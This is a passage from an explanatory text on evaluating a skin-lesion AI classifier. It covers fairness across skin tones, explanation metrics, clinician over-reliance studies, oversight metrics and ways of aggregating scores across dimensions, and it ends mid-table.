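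The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes another image test, which did find a significant gap. In 2025, Patel Housley and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, and its sensitivity for melanoma was significantly lower for skin types III–VI than for lighter skin.

### More data or a narrower use

Oversampling, a form of stratified sampling, is the most direct remedy. The tester could draw 250 cancers from each skin-tone group, instead of the 40 on dark skin that a random sample happens to contain. The extra cases would have to come from other clinics or a longer collection period.

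Recruiting enough people from a group doesn't guarantee enough positive cases. *A Structured Review of Deep Learning Approaches and Image-Preprocessing Techniques* describes Carter and colleagues' trial of an AI that reads skin allergy tests. Of the 206 participants, 47% had darker skin (types IV–VI), an unusually high share. But the trial produced only 132 allergic reactions. If these were spread evenly across participants, about 62 were in the darker-skinned group, too few to estimate the AI's sensitivity for that group to within ten percentage points.

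Pooling, or combining, data from several clinics works if the clinics use similar cameras and see similar patients. Pooling data from neighbouring groups can hide poor performance on one of them. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that two medical AI models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, did worst on skin type VI, scoring 28.1% and 9.8%. A combined figure for types IV–VI could have concealed how poor those results were.

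If the evidence remains too limited, the developer can restrict the intended use. NICE's *Recommendations* allow the NHS to use DERM for three years while its maker, Skin Analytics, collects more evidence, with a healthcare professional reviewing every case in people with black or brown skin. The company says DERM's approval covers automatic discharge for all skin types but that its platform supports the extra review. The US label of DermaSensor, the device for primary care doctors, contains a milder restriction. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* reproduces the label's warning that there is less data on melanoma in skin types IV–VI, so doctors should base referrals of suspicious pigmented lesions in these patients mainly on their own clinical concern.

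A restriction protects patients from an unproven program but may deny them a useful one. NICE's arrangement mostly avoids this problem because patients get both the program and a human review. But the review depends on the reviewer's accuracy, and the company told NICE that healthcare professionals are less accurate at assessing skin lesions in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups.

Some restrictions on use disadvantage a group without mentioning it. DERM and DermaSensor are not for use on the palms or soles, where people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have lesions. A program could be equally sensitive for every group on the lesions it accepts and still exclude a larger share of one group's cancers. The assessor should report the share excluded for each group next to the sensitivity.

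### Pass marks for gaps

The four-fifths rule from US employment practice is the best-known numerical limit on group differences. A hiring process comes under suspicion if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) turns this into a formal test for classifiers, with 0.8 as the threshold.

The rule is a poor test of fairness in the clinic. If the program missed all 160 cancers on dark skin but still raised its 1,984 false alarms there, it would flag 9.9% of lesions on dark skin and 12.0% on lighter skin, a ratio of 0.83, and pass. Applying the rule to sensitivity doesn't help much. A program with sensitivities of 95% and 76% would pass, since 76% is four-fifths of 95%, but it would miss nearly five times as large a share of cancers in one group as in the other. Applied to miss rates, the rule becomes very strict,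 and a program with miss rates of 2% and 3% would fail.

Medical regulation doesn't provide a ready-made limit either. Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) sets the FDA's requirements for skin-lesion software that assists doctors trained in skin cancer. The software must detect at least 90% of lesions likely to spread, unless the developer can justify a lower figure clinically. Developers must analyse results by skin type and other risk factors, and the label must give performance for every clinically relevant subgroup and name groups for which the device hasn't been validated. But the rule doesn't limit the gap between groups or apply the 90% minimum to each group separately. With the clinic's mix of patients, a program that found 98% of cancers on lighter skin and none on dark skin would reach 90.2% overall. The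 subgroup analysis would reveal the gap, and the FDA would then have to decide what to do.

The clinic could require a small gap between groups, a minimum level for every group, or both. A small gap on its own is a weak requirement, because a program that misses 30% of cancers in every group has no gap. A minimum sensitivity of 95% for each group follows from the same reasoning about harm as the overall pass mark, and it takes less data to check. If the true miss rate is 3%, a test needs about 630 cancers in a group for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 5%. Showing that two such groups differ by less than two percentage points takes about 900 cancers in each.

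Performance can still differ greatly between groups when each group meets the minimum. A program that detects 95% of cancers in one group and 99.5% in another meets the minimum in both, but it misses 5% of cancers in the first group and 0.5% in the second. The developer should therefore report the gap and explain why they couldn't reduce it further.

The same minimum sensitivity may also protect groups unequally. If dermatologists catch fewer of the program's misses on dark skin, the program needs a higher sensitivity for people with dark skin to keep the overall risk to patients the same.

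### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

In the test, the program missed 7.5% of cancers on dark skin and 2.6% on lighter skin. If these are the true rates, the developer could close the gap by raising the threshold for lighter skin until the program missed 7.5% there too. The program would then get a perfect score on a metric that measures only the gap, even though it would miss 90 more cancers a year on lighter skin and no fewer on dark skin.

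Missing a cancer in one patient doesn't help to find one in another, so equality here doesn't require one group to get less, as it can when a fixed number of jobs has gone mostly to men. The developer can instead lower the threshold for dark skin to match the 2.6% miss rate, which would find about eight more cancers a year. The clinic counts one missed cancer as equal to 100 false alarms, so this is worthwhile if it causes fewer than about 780 extra false alarms. That many would lower specificity in the group by roughly four percentage points. If the change would cause more, the developer needs a better model for dark skin. Separate thresholds also require a reliable measurement of each patient's skin tone.

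### Representative training data or a test of the finished model

The AI Act requires sufficiently representative data, and Poretschkin and colleagues call representative training data vital. Brunner and colleagues go further and want training, validation and test data to be free of bias. The reasoning is that a model learns from examples, so it will probably do worse on people it has rarely seen.

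Nessler and colleagues argue that representative training data can't guarantee fairness. Training examples don't all influence the finished model equally, and developers can't ensure that they do, so only a statistical test of the finished model can establish whether it is fair. They think rules restricting how developers compose the training set are at best futile and may do harm, since developers often improve a model by deliberately departing from the natural mix. In the clinic, only 8% of the cancers in strictly representative training data would be on dark skin. A developer who wanted the program to work well for patients with dark skin might raise that share to half.

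An experiment that the review of AI for darker skin attributes to Aggarwal (2021) used 150 images of skin cancers on skin types I–III and 150 on types IV–VI. Models trained on the lighter-skin images were better at telling melanoma from basal cell carcinoma. The sets were small, but equal numbers clearly didn't guarantee equal performance. Skin tone may not be the most important thing to balance. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) measured only a small effect of skin tone and puts more weight on which diseases are present. A training set with every skin tone but few of the diseases common in one population could therefore still produce a model that fails for that population.

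Nessler and colleagues are right that the composition of the training data can't replace a test. But the test they want is hardest to carry out for small groups, where the clinic may wait years for enough cancers. Until then, the training data can help identify groups for which the device may work badly. DermaSensor's training data included only 11 patients with known skin types V or VI, and the skin type of 367 others was unknown. This is a good reason to collect test cases from those groups first, though it doesn't prove that the device works badly for them.

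## Measuring transparency and human oversight

The clinic's 95% pass mark for sensitivity assumes that dermatologists catch 80% of the cancers the program misses. Whether they do depends on what they know about the program, which assessors study under transparency, and on how they respond when it is wrong, which assessors study under human oversight.

### Who needs to know what

Forster and colleagues set separate transparency objectives for users, affected people and experts. Each group needs different information, so each needs its own metric. Poretschkin and colleagues add auditability as a separate risk area.

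| Group | What they need to know | Possible metric |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists (users) | When to rely on the output | Share of wrong outputs they reject and of right ones they accept |
| Patients (affected people) | That a program contributed, and how to question the result | Share who can explain this after the consultation |
| Engineers (experts) | What in the photograph drives the output | Faithfulness and stability of explanations |
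| Auditors | What happened in a particular case | Share of past cases they can reconstruct from the records |

The auditors' metric is the easiest to test. If they pick 59 past cases at random and can reconstruct all of them, they can be 95% confident that the records are adequate for more than 95% of cases.

These roles overlap in practice. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes interviews in which people adopted the viewpoints of roles other than their own. A dermatologist who wants to know why the program missed a melanoma, for example, needs the auditor's records.

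Users may care less about explanations of single results than developers expect. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 91% rated accuracy and performance figures as essential or highly important for trusting an AI tool. About 90% said the same of information about its limitations, and 82% of information about the data and populations behind it. A developer can provide all of this in the tool's instructions, using the taxonomy of transparency information in ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) as a checklist.

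### IEEE 7001: levels instead of a score

The engineering association IEEE has a standard that grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and how its working group made transparency testable. Each level requires a particular feature, and the assessor only checks whether the system has it. The table summarizes the draft's levels for robots.

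| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of inputs, commands and actions |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also gives reasons for those decisions |
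| 5 | Not defined in this version | Tools for visualising the log |

The final version, IEEE 7001-2021, came out in March 2022 and also covers medical diagnosis systems.

The result is a profile with one level for each group, because the levels are ordinal and averaging them would be meaningless. The lesion classifier might reach level 3 for users because it highlights suspicious areas of the photograph, level 2 for investigators because it logs every output, and level 1 for the public. Patients fit awkwardly into these groups, since they are neither users nor bystanders.

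A developer can also use the levels as minimum requirements. Winfield and colleagues imagine a company that designs a vacuum cleaner robot for hospitals. The company requires level 2 for users and level 3 for investigators, and records that higher levels are unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. A buyer needs this detail because a system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading.

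Checking that a feature exists doesn't show that it works. A classifier that highlighted the centre of every photograph would appear to have a "why" function, even if the centre had no influence on its output. The draft requires honest information, but the levels don't measure honesty. Winikoff and colleagues think an explanation that doesn't reflect the system's actual reasons can be worse than none. Their scoresheet does include questions about how reliable the explanations are and what the developer did to make them reliable.

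### Scoring an explanation

Many explanation methods assign a weight to each feature of the input, such as a region of a photograph. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists six families of metrics for such explanations, including faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's behaviour. Testers usually measure it by removing the features that the explanation names as important and checking how much the output changes. They measure robustness, also called stability, by changing the photograph so slightly that the output stays the same and comparing the explanations before and after. A simple measure of complexity is the number of features that carry, say, 90% of the total weight. Faithfulness matters most, because an explanation that always highlights the centre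 of the photograph is perfectly stable and very simple, even if the model relies on other parts.

There are several ways to calculate faithfulness, and they can contradict one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this with a constructed example that has four features. The numbers below are from that example, converted to percentages, with the features relabelled as those of a skin lesion. The program gives a lesion a 100% probability of being malignant. Removing only the border lowers this by 60 percentage points, only the colour by 15, only the texture by 10 and only the size by 5.

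Explanation A names border and colour as the two most important features. Testers can score it in three ways:

- *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in probability when they remove the named features. Texture and size alone give 30%, so the drop is 100 − 30 = 70 points. A large drop is good, because it means the model depended on those features.
- *Sufficiency* is the drop when they keep only the named features. Border and colour alone give 5%, so the drop is 95 points. Here a small drop is good, because it means the named features were enough.
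- *Infidelity* is the average squared difference between each feature's weight and the drop from removing that feature alone. Explanation A has weights of 60, 15, 10 and 5, which match the drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0, the best possible score.

Explanation B has weights of 10, 20, 15 and 5, so its infidelity is (50² + 5² + 5² + 0²) / 4, or about 638.

| Explanation | Features named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
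|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Border, colour | 70 | 95 | **0** |
| B | Colour, texture | 75 | **65** | 638 |
| C | Texture, size | **95** | 70 | 700 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. C has the highest comprehensiveness even though it names the two features that matter least individually, because the model's output depends on them in combination with the others. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure has to be justified by what the explanation is meant to show. Comprehensiveness is the natural test if the explanation is meant to show that the program would not have flagged the lesion without these features, and sufficiency is the natural test if it is meant to show that these features were enough for a flag.

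Faithfulness metrics disagree on real models too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one was often ranked lowest by another. The 2026 paper recommends reporting several metrics along with their disagreements. Results also depend on the data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), explanations failed a faithfulness test 6% of the time on house-price data and 20–26% of the time on wine data. They failed a test of whether explanations respond proportionally 33–51% of the time on the house-price data and 69–70% of the time on the wine data. Removing features from a photograph is also a problem, because a black patch makes the image unlike anything in the training data and can change the output by itself.

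Some explanations barely depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output. Two of the methods they tested, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, still highlighted much the same parts of the image with those layers randomized. An assessor should run this check before any other, since a method that fails it can't show what the lesion classifier has learned.

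### Testing what people understand

A faithful explanation is of little use if the dermatologist misreads it. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), researchers often evaluate explanations by asking users how much they trust the system, but this measures an attitude. Dermatologists could instead take a comprehension test with right and wrong answers, in which they read the instructions and then judge whether the program's output would be meaningful in ten situations. One situation should be a suspected basal cell carcinoma, which the program's training data seems to count as benign. If 12 of 20 dermatologists think that "benign" rules out this carcinoma, the instructions have failed, even if they are complete.

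Another test is to show half of a group of dermatologists explanations of the program's earlier outputs, then ask the whole group to predict its output on new photographs. If both halves predict equally well, the explanations probably taught the first half little about the program.

The law gives developers little reason to test how explanations actually affect users. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) notes that the draft AI Act didn't address these effects. It also says that standards bodies, which industry influences, are likely to favour transparency that shows compliance over transparency that empowers users.

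Better explanations don't necessarily lead to better decisions. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An assessor therefore has to observe decisions to find out whether oversight works.

### How often doctors reject wrong advice

In a reader study, doctors judge cases with known diagnoses, and researchers compare their decisions with and without AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions each. The dermatologists first rated each lesion without the AI, then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers deliberately gave wrong AI ratings for five of the images.

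When dermatologists' first judgement was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they corrected themselves in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). This rate is called *relative AI reliance*. When their first judgement was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their judgement in 86% of cases (487 of 569), a rate called *relative self-reliance*.

The 86% is above the 80% catch rate that the clinic assumes, but it excludes lesions that the dermatologists had already misjudged. The full results for wrong advice are less reassuring.

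| First judgement | Final judgement | Cases with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 543 |

The final judgement was right in 490 of 1,115 cases, or 44%. If doctors in the clinic caught 44% of the cancers the AI missed, the pass mark for sensitivity would have to rise from 95% to about 98.2%. The figure doesn't apply directly to missed cancers, because it also includes false alarms and counts undecided answers as wrong. But it shows that doctors can resist wrong advice and still fail to catch most of the AI's errors.

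The dermatologists in this study relied on the AI too little, and their overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65%. In an earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, dermatologists who were wrong when the AI was right switched 46% of the time.

Other clinicians have been much more likely to follow wrong advice. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* tested 50 general practitioners with a fictitious AI tool for skin lesions. Right advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only 10% of them disagreed with wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it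 was wrong. For very experienced readers the share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures may not apply to everyday use, because the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Following the AI's advice can still correct more errors than it causes. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians accepted 79% of the recommendations that contradicted their first diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's output and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. An acceptance rate is therefore of little use unless the assessor counts correct and incorrect advice separately.

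Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these experiments. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a study in which 73% of dermatologists said that a benign AI result wouldn't make them less likely to biopsy a lesion they found suspicious. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) compared stated trust with behaviour among 68 clinicians, mostly nurses. They reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the right ones.

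### Measuring the clinic's own catch rate

None of these studies measured how many of a real program's missed cancers dermatologists catch. The clinic could do so as follows:

1. Run the program on lesions with confirmed diagnoses and collect the cancers it misses. With a sensitivity of 95%, about 1,200 malignant lesions yield 60 misses.
2. Mix these with many lesions that the program classified correctly, both benign and malignant.
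3. Show dermatologists each case with the program's output, as they would see it at work, and record whether they would order a biopsy.
4. Divide the number of missed cancers they would biopsy by the number of missed cancers they saw.
5. Repeat the study once the dermatologists have used the program for several months.

The first step requires the program's real misses, which are probably harder than average. Küper and colleagues instead chose at random which images would come with wrong advice.

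If dermatologists catch 48 of the 60 missed cancers, the catch rate is 80%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as about 70%. A cautious clinic would assume 70% and require the AI to have a sensitivity of nearly 97%. Asking ten dermatologists to read the same 60 lesions would show how much they differ, but it wouldn't provide 600 independent results. The same study can also measure how often dermatologists dismiss correct flags. To show that they dismiss fewer than 1%, they would have to accept about 300 correctly flagged cancers in a row.

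Study conditions can make dermatologists more alert than usual. In the reader study for *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, every batch of ten images contained two melanomas, whereas only one in 50 lesions at the clinic is malignant. Simulated consultations are closer to real practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used them before clinical use to study both the benefit of a voice-based assistant and over-reliance on it.

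### Time, overrides and workload

A reader study covers errors on individual patients, but people who oversee a system also have to notice when the whole system has gone wrong, and stop it. *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* (2024) criticises existing risk management frameworks for lacking metrics for human-related threats, so the assessor has to define these metrics for each application.

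*Time to notice* runs from the start of a fault to the first report, and *time to intervene* runs from that report until someone stops or corrects the system. Suppose a new camera lowers the lesion classifier's sensitivity from 95% to 85%. The program then misses about four more cancers a week, so if staff take ten weeks to notice and two to switch off the classifier, it will miss about 46 more in total. The clinic can measure both times in an exercise by secretly feeding altered photographs into a copy of the system.

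For a fast system such as a car, the share of human takeovers completed in time is a better metric than the average takeover time. If a driver has five seconds to take over, many takeovers may come too late even when the average is four seconds.

*Override success* is the share of override attempts after which the system does what the person wanted. For example, when a dermatologist changes "benign" to "biopsy", the override succeeds only if the patient gets a biopsy appointment. Testers should include difficult cases, such as an override made after the letter to the patient has gone out.

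*Workload* affects all the other metrics. With 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the program raises 11,700 flags a year, or about 47 per working day, and five in six are false alarms. The assessor should therefore measure the catch rate at the clinic's normal pace and again on a busy day, using comparable cases. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other unlimited time, but the groups also saw different cases, so the study can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

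### Making qualitative judgements repeatable

Some questions need human judgement, such as whether an explanation suits a frightened patient or whether a junior dermatologist feels free to overrule the program. Assessors can still make these judgements more consistent by following the kind of rigorous procedure that Mattioli and colleagues call for.

Graders usually work from a rubric, which describes in advance what each grade requires. They are much less likely to disagree about whether an explanation "names at least one feature that a dermatologist can find in the photograph" than about whether it "is clear." At least two people should grade the same sample independently before discussing it.

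Their raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two assessors each rate 90 of 100 explanations as adequate, and give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. If they had handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

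A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.44 suggests that the rubric needs improvement. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two assessors. Neither statistic measures whether the assessors are right, since two engineers may agree that an explanation is clear even if no patient understands it.

### Does transparency need a number?

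*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* criticises existing frameworks for relying mainly on high-level questions and calls for more quantifiable metrics and benchmarks. Such metrics and benchmarks would let buyers compare products and make it harder for a developer to pass an assessment just by supplying a long manual.

Winikoff and colleagues, by contrast, use no numbers in their scoresheet. They consider it inadequate to rate each system's explainability with a single number from 1 to 7, as an earlier method did. A buyer who sees a 5 can't tell whether the system lacks a "what if" function or gives unreliable reasons. The IEEE working group had a related difficulty deciding what to require or how to measure compliance without knowing what people wanted the transparency for.

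That difficulty is a good reason to measure how well transparency serves its purposes, such as helping people catch errors, rather than transparency itself. A clinic can't do much with a transparency score of 5 out of 7. But if it learns that its dermatologists catch only 60% of the program's misses, it can raise the pass mark to 97.5% or have them record their own diagnosis before they see the output.

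## Combining results across dimensions

By this stage the clinic may have a sensitivity, a miss rate for each skin-tone group, a catch rate and a set of grades for the program's explanations. It still has to make one decision about the program, or choose between two products if two are available. Aggregation means combining results on several metrics or dimensions into one judgement.

The clinic could set a pass mark for every dimension and reject any program that misses one. It could calculate a single score, in which a good result on one dimension makes up for a poor result on another. Or it could set out the results side by side as a profile and leave the judgement to people.

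Separate pass marks protect best against a hidden failure, because excellent explanations can't make up for missed cancers. But pass marks can't rank two programs that both pass, and good programs fail more often as more marks are added. A program with a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests has a 53% chance of passing all six. A single score can rank any set of programs, but the ranking depends on choices that a reader can't see in the score. A profile keeps all the information, although two committees may draw opposite conclusions from it.

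### The Confiance.ai method

Mattioli and colleagues set out a way to build a single score in four steps.

1. Arrange the attributes in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the root and specific attributes at the leaves. The main branches are technology, interaction, ethics, and intermediaries such as certification bodies.
2. Attach a metric or an assessment method to each leaf, for example sensitivity for accuracy.
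3. Convert every result to a common scale, on which 0 means that the property is completely absent and 1 means that the system fully satisfies the criterion.
4. Choose an aggregation function, which turns several scores into one, and work up the tree to the root.

In symbols, the overall score is

u(*x*) = F(u₁(*x*₁), …, uₙ(*x*ₙ))

where *x*ᵢ is the result on metric *i*, uᵢ converts it to the common scale and F is the aggregation function. F has to give 0 when every score is 0 and 1 when every score is 1, and it must never fall when one of the scores rises. The average and the minimum both meet these conditions, so the assessor needs other grounds for choosing between them.

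Converting results to scores, the third step, requires a judgment about how much differences in performance matter. Suppose the clinic gives a sensitivity of 80% a score of 0 and a sensitivity of 98% a score of 1. If the score rises linearly between them, 90% scores 0.56. But the pass mark is 95%, so the clinic may consider a program with 90% hardly better than one with 80%.

Mattioli and colleagues recommend the MACBETH method for building such scales. The assessor shows people two levels of performance at a time and asks whether the difference in attractiveness between them is very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. The assessor then calculates numbers that fit the answers, so that a difference people judged stronger is always larger on the scale. If no numbers fit, the answers contradict one another and the assessor has to ask again. The judgements in this table are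 invented.

| Sensitivity | Judged improvement on the level above | Straight-line score | A score that fits the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | Weak | 0.56 | 0.2 |
| 95% | Very strong | 0.83 | 0.7 |
| 98% | Moderate | 1 | 1 |

A program with 90% sensitivity loses more than half its score without being retested. The method's main advantage is that most people find it easier to call a difference "strong" than to give it a number. The scale still reflects the values of whoever answered, and patients might answer differently from the developer.

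In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues described the fourth step as work in progress. They explained how to construct a score and illustrated the approach with individual metrics, but they had not yet tried an aggregation function on a real system or tested whether the score was any good.

### One comparison, three rules

Suppose the clinic has to choose between two lesion classifiers, and assessors have already converted their results to the common scale.

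| | Reliability | Fairness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| System B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, both systems average 0.70. The minimum, which counts only the worst score, gives A 0.3 and B 0.7.

An average treats the criteria as independent, so a gain in fairness adds the same amount to the total whether the program is reliable or useless. The minimum, at the other extreme, gives A no credit for its two scores of 0.9. Mattioli and colleagues suggest the Choquet integral for criteria that interact, and it allows rules between these two extremes. The assessor gives every combination of criteria a value μ, which is the total score a system would deserve if it scored 1 on those criteria and 0 on the others.

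Here each criterion alone has a value of 0.2, any two together have 0.5 and all three have 1. To calculate the integral, the assessor puts a system's scores in order from lowest, *x*₍₁₎, to highest, *x*₍ₙ₎, and sets *x*₍₀₎ to 0. Then

C(*x*) = Σ (*x*₍ᵢ₎ − *x*₍ᵢ₋₁₎) × μ(Aᵢ)

where Aᵢ contains the criterion in place *i* and all those ranked above it. For system A:

1. The lowest score is 0.3, and all three criteria reach it. This contributes 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.
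2. The next score is 0.9, a rise of 0.6. Only reliability and transparency reach it, so it contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.
3. The highest score is also 0.9, a rise of 0, so it contributes 0 × 0.2 = 0.

The total for A is 0.60. System B scores 0.7 on all three criteria, so its total is 0.7 × 1 = 0.70. With these values, the lowest of the three scores always counts for 50% of the total, the middle one for 30% and the highest for 20%.

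B wins because A's two strong criteria are worth only 0.5 together, compared with two-thirds under equal weights. The other 0.5 depends on fairness, where A is weak. *BACQ* (2024), which proposes the Choquet integral for comparing quantum computers, calls two criteria complementary if both scores have to be high for the total to be high. An assessor can express this by valuing the pair at more than the sum of the two criteria's separate values. If the two criteria largely measure the same thing, the assessor can value the pair at less than that sum. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) uses the integral this way to soften the effect of correlated criteria on a ranking of countries.

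*The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (Labreuche, 2008) gives a theoretical argument for the integral as well. It starts from what a decision maker prefers on each criterion and how the criteria interact, adds some conditions that seem intuitive, and shows that only the Choquet integral satisfies them all. This supports using the integral if one accepts the conditions, but the assessor still has to choose a value for each group of criteria. A's total is 0.3 plus 0.6 times the value of reliability and transparency together, so A beats B only if the assessor values that pair above two-thirds.

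The assessor also needs many such values. Three criteria require six, and the six dimensions of the Fraunhofer catalogue would require 62. A simpler version, which *BACQ* describes as a good compromise, allows interactions only between pairs. It needs 20 values for six dimensions, which is still a lot for a group of dermatologists and patients to provide.

### How the verdict can reverse

A and B tie under equal weights, but any change to the weight on fairness breaks the tie. If fairness has weight *w* and the other two criteria share the rest equally, A's average is 0.9 − 0.6*w* and B's is always 0.7. A wins if fairness counts for less than a third and B wins if it counts for more, so equal weights are as much a choice as any others.

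The same happens with real test results. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) applied different weights to published scores for eight older language models on eight characteristics. When three kinds of robustness shared 60% of the weight, GPT-4 came first with 71.9 points, GPT-3.5 second with 71.8, and Llama 2 third with 69.7. When avoiding toxic language had 30% of the weight and each of the other seven characteristics had 10%, Llama 2 came first with 75.8 and GPT-4 third with 63.6.

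The conversion to a common scale can reverse a verdict even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the fairness score depends on the gap between two groups' miss rates, with no gap scoring 1 and a gap of ten percentage points scoring 0. A's gap is seven points and B's is three, so they score 0.3 and 0.7. If the assessor sets the zero score at a gap of 20 points instead, A's fairness rises to 0.65 and B's to 0.85, and A has the higher overall score, 0.82 to 0.75. If the zero score is set at eight points, B has the higher overall score, 0.68 to 0.64. *FederatedTrust* (2023), which describes a trust score for models that several organisations train together, lists the strong influence of such scoring functions among its limitations.

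Correlated metrics can have the same effect, because the average then counts one quality more than once. Suppose the developer of A reports two closely related measures of reliability, both 0.9, and the assessor averages four scores instead of three. A rises to 0.75 and beats B. If the assessor splits fairness into two related measures instead, both 0.3 for A, A falls to 0.60 and loses. A tree reduces this problem if the assessor first averages the related metrics within each branch. But someone has to decide which metrics belong together. Explainability, for example, could go under ethics or interaction, and Mattioli and colleagues call their own choice arbitrary.

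An assessor can test a verdict by changing these choices one at a time:

- Vary the weights and find the point at which the winner changes.
- Move the ends of each scale within a range that stakeholders consider reasonable.
- Leave out each metric in turn, and merge those that are closely correlated.
- Repeat the calculation with another aggregation function.

If B wins almost every time, the clinic can choose it without settling the exact weights. If the winner keeps changing, as it does here, the clinic has to discuss how much fairness matters and shouldn't choose based on a difference in the second decimal place. The assessor should also record the original weights and scales before seeing the results, for the same reason that pass marks should be set in advance.

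### Preference sampling and Pareto comparison

Preference sampling, Steinle's own proposal, compares systems under thousands of randomly drawn sets of weights. For each set, a computer calculates every system's weighted sum and records the winner. A system's trustworthiness score is the share of sets for which it wins. Users can make the draws favour a characteristic, and can narrow the spread of the draws if they are more confident in that preference.

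Steinle, of the US research organisation MITRE, tried this on two collections of test results. TrustLLM covers 21 language models and six characteristics, and DecodingTrust supplied the eight models above. With no preference among the characteristics, GPT-4 won 44.9% of draws on TrustLLM. With a slight preference for privacy, a Llama 2 model came first with 44.0%. In both collections, GPT-4 came first when the draws emphasised robustness and Llama 2 came first when they emphasised privacy, but the winners for fairness differed.

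Preference sampling is quick and, unlike a plain average, shows how preferences affect the result. But it has a serious weakness as a measure of trustworthiness, which is that a model earns nothing for coming second. On TrustLLM, ERNIE came second of 21 models by averaging but scored 0.0% in preference sampling. Open Assistant came 17th by averaging but scored 9.8%, because it did best on fairness. Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise frequent runners-up. A model's score also depends on which others it is compared with, so an unsafe model could score 100% if the others were worse.

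If every set of weights is equally likely, system A scores higher overall with about 56% of them and B with about 44%. A clinic that saw only these percentages would choose A, even though A's fairness score is 0.3.

Pareto comparison needs no weights. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The assessor discards every dominated system and keeps the rest, which are called Pareto optimal. This rule is hard to object to, but it rarely leaves only one system. For example, neither A nor B dominates the other. In Steinle's experiments, 11 of the 21 models on TrustLLM and seven of the eight on DecodingTrust were Pareto optimal. When Steinle also applied the comparison to TrustLLM's more detailed sub-characteristics, all 21 models remained.

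Only five of those 11 models and four of those seven ever won a draw, even with up to 100 million draws. Steinle concludes that Pareto optimality is a poor standard for trustworthiness, since the other models would be best only for an exceptionally narrow set of preferences. This conclusion relies on weighted sums, which can exclude a balanced system completely. Suppose three classifiers have these scores:

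| | Reliability | Fairness |
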